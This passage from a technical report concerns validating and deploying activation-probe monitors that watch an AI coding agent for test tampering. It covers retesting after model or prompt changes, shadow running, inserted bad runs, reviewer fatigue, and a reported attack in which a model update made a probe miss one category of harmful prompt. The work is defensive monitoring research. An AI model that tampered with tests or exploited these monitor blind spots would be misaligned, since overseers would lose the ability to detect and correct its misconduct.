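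The method did better when the same model was fine-tuned. After LoRA and QLoRA updates to Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 of AUROC, while probes on angles lost at most 0.012. Bakker and Louizos measured this on a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming. Duan found ordinary probes comparatively stable on the same collection. How much a probe degrades therefore depends on the particular fine-tune, so the company can't rely on published figures for its own.

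Work on this method has not yet covered long contexts or conversations with several turns. The method might give the engineers a usable first probe for a new model, but they would still have to test the probe on that model and set its threshold.

### Changes that call for a new test

New weights are only one of the changes that can make old evidence invalid:

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Reason |
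|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Ranking, threshold, gain over text, resistance to evasion | The same text produces different activations, and the agent may behave differently |
| Agent harness | Coverage of the run, then the threshold | The harness may summarise earlier, retry more often or start sub-agents |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | Threshold, and labels if permissions have changed | Every later activation draws on the prompt, and an edit that was tampering may now be allowed |
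| Tools | Coverage, and detection of new kinds of misconduct | With access to a database, the agent could alter the data that a test reads |
| Context length | Combining rule, and false alarms per run | Longer runs dilute averages and contain more chances for a stray alarm |
| Mix of tasks | False positive rate, and the share of alarms that are real | Honest work in a new area may score high, and tampering may be more or less common |

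Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the successor model also had a different prompt format or default system text. The probes then flagged harmless requests that sounded alarming 2.4 to 10.4 times as often, but Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of these changes from that of the new weights.

Labels usually outlast the other evidence because they describe what the agent did, not how a model represented it. When the weights change, engineers can run the labelled transcripts through the new model, record its activations and retest the probe without relabelling them. This tests the probe only on the old agent's work, so they also need some fresh runs from the new agent, which may tamper in ways the old one did not.

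The amount of retesting can depend on how much the model has changed. Duan's results suggest that a quick check on stored runs is enough after quantisation. A switch to a new base model means repeating nearly all of the validation.

### What shadow running can measure

Shadow running shows how often the monitor would raise an alarm on live work. With 2,740 runs a day and alarms on 1% of them, the company would expect about 27 alarms a day. If the runs are independent, the daily count would rarely exceed 43 by chance, so a doubled alarm rate should be visible within a day or two. The engineers can also measure how much the monitor slows the agent and how many runs the recorder loses at busy times.

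The alarm rate may change because the agent is tampering more, a team has started an unusual project, or an update has changed the monitor's scores. The engineers can narrow down the cause by scoring the stored runs again. If the scores for those runs have changed, the update is at least part of the cause.

Anthropic's figures illustrate why a monitor needs testing on live traffic. The first two designs by Cunningham and colleagues were both set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries on production traffic. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% in shadow deployment, slightly more than the 0.038% and 0.036% of the two designs before it, so the case for it rests on its lower compute use and on red-teaming. Its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the flag rate would have to be measured again for a successor model.

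A shadow run does not reveal the cases a monitor misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a false positive rate of zero and no visible faults. Engineers can check for missed cases by inserting known bad runs into the traffic, using copies of repositories where the tampering does no harm. For example, they could insert 14 independent bad runs and investigate if the monitor catches fewer than eight. They would investigate needlessly about 1% of the time if the monitor still catches 80% of tampering, and would notice a drop to 40% about 85% of the time.

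Shire and Kim tested a similar check against a deliberate attack, assuming that the attacker controlled the model update and wanted the probe to miss one category of harmful prompt. In one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without disturbing the overall AUROC or the estimated false-alarm rate. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed each of these successful attacks. But such prompts protect only the categories they cover, and only while the attacker doesn't know them. The company's inserted runs have the same limits.

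Nor does shadow running show how people and agents react to alarms, because they never experience one.

### The case for switching the monitor on early

Testing takes time, and the agent is working in the meantime. The argument for deploying a monitor before the evidence is complete has three premises:

1. The monitor costs very little to run.
2. It only adds reviews, so nobody is worse off than without it.
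3. Live data is the best test data, and the company gets it only by using the monitor.

Delaying deployment means missing tampering that the monitor would catch. If the agent does a million runs a year and tampers in one of every 10,000, it tampers about eight times a month. A monitor that catches 80% of these cases would send six or seven a month to a reviewer, who would almost never find one by picking runs at random.

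The first premise is true of the computation but not of the reviewers' time, which usually costs far more.

The second premise fails if reviewers have no spare time. Suppose they can read 5,000 runs a year, and all the runs they now read are ones flagged by a text monitor. They find 60 of the year's 100 tampering runs this way. One in 126 of the probe's alarms is a real case. If the reviewers give half their time to the probe's alarms, they will find about 20 cases there and 30 among the text monitor's alarms. The total is about 50, ten fewer than before, even if the two monitors never flag the same run.

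False assurance can do similar damage. Suppose developers reviewing the agent's code before merging it catch 50 of 100 tampering runs, and an untested monitor independently catches 30. Together they catch 65. But if the developers trust the monitor, read less carefully and catch only 20% of what it misses, the total falls to 44, which is fewer than the 50 the developers would have caught without the monitor.

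Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson expected of staff who monitor networks. A reviewer who has dismissed 125 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next. Inserted bad runs can be used to measure this too, if the reviewers don't know which runs they are. If the monitor flags ten inserted runs and the reviewers recognise only four as bad, improving the monitor's detection won't help much.

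The third premise is partly right, since live runs represent the company's work better than any benchmark. But the company can get the same data by running the monitor in shadow mode and reviewing a random sample of runs, without letting an untested alarm stop anyone's work. The argument therefore supports recording and scoring runs immediately, and reading a few of them if the company adds reviewing time, but it doesn't support automatic blocking.

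A reasonable compromise is to start early in a role where errors do little harm, and to give the monitor more authority only when it meets a condition written down beforehand:

| Role | What happens to a high score | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody acts on it | The recorder captures whole runs without noticeably slowing the agent |
| Fixed number of reviews | Reviewers read the day's highest-scoring runs and a few random ones | The probe ranks held-out tampering above chance, and the reviews don't displace better ones |
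| Alarms at a threshold | Every run above the threshold goes to review | The false-alarm limit holds on later runs in shadow, and reviewers recognise the inserted bad runs they receive |
| Automatic blocking | The harness stops the action | The score is ready in time, attackers with realistic access rarely get past it, and a trial shows less tampering at an acceptable cost in lost work |
| Support for a safety case | The company counts on the monitor to justify running the agent | Tests cover evasion by the agent and show how often the other safeguards fail on the same runs |

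The company should set the numbers in these conditions before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a monitor will be tempted to accept whatever performance it achieved.

Engineers should also be able to withdraw a monitor from a role. After they change the model, they can keep using the probe to select a fixed number of runs for daily review as long as it still ranks the stored tampering runs well, because that role needs no threshold. Blocking is harder to suspend because the agent would then work without it. The engineers should instead run the new model alongside the old one, repeat the tests on the new model, and move the agent over only after the monitor passes.
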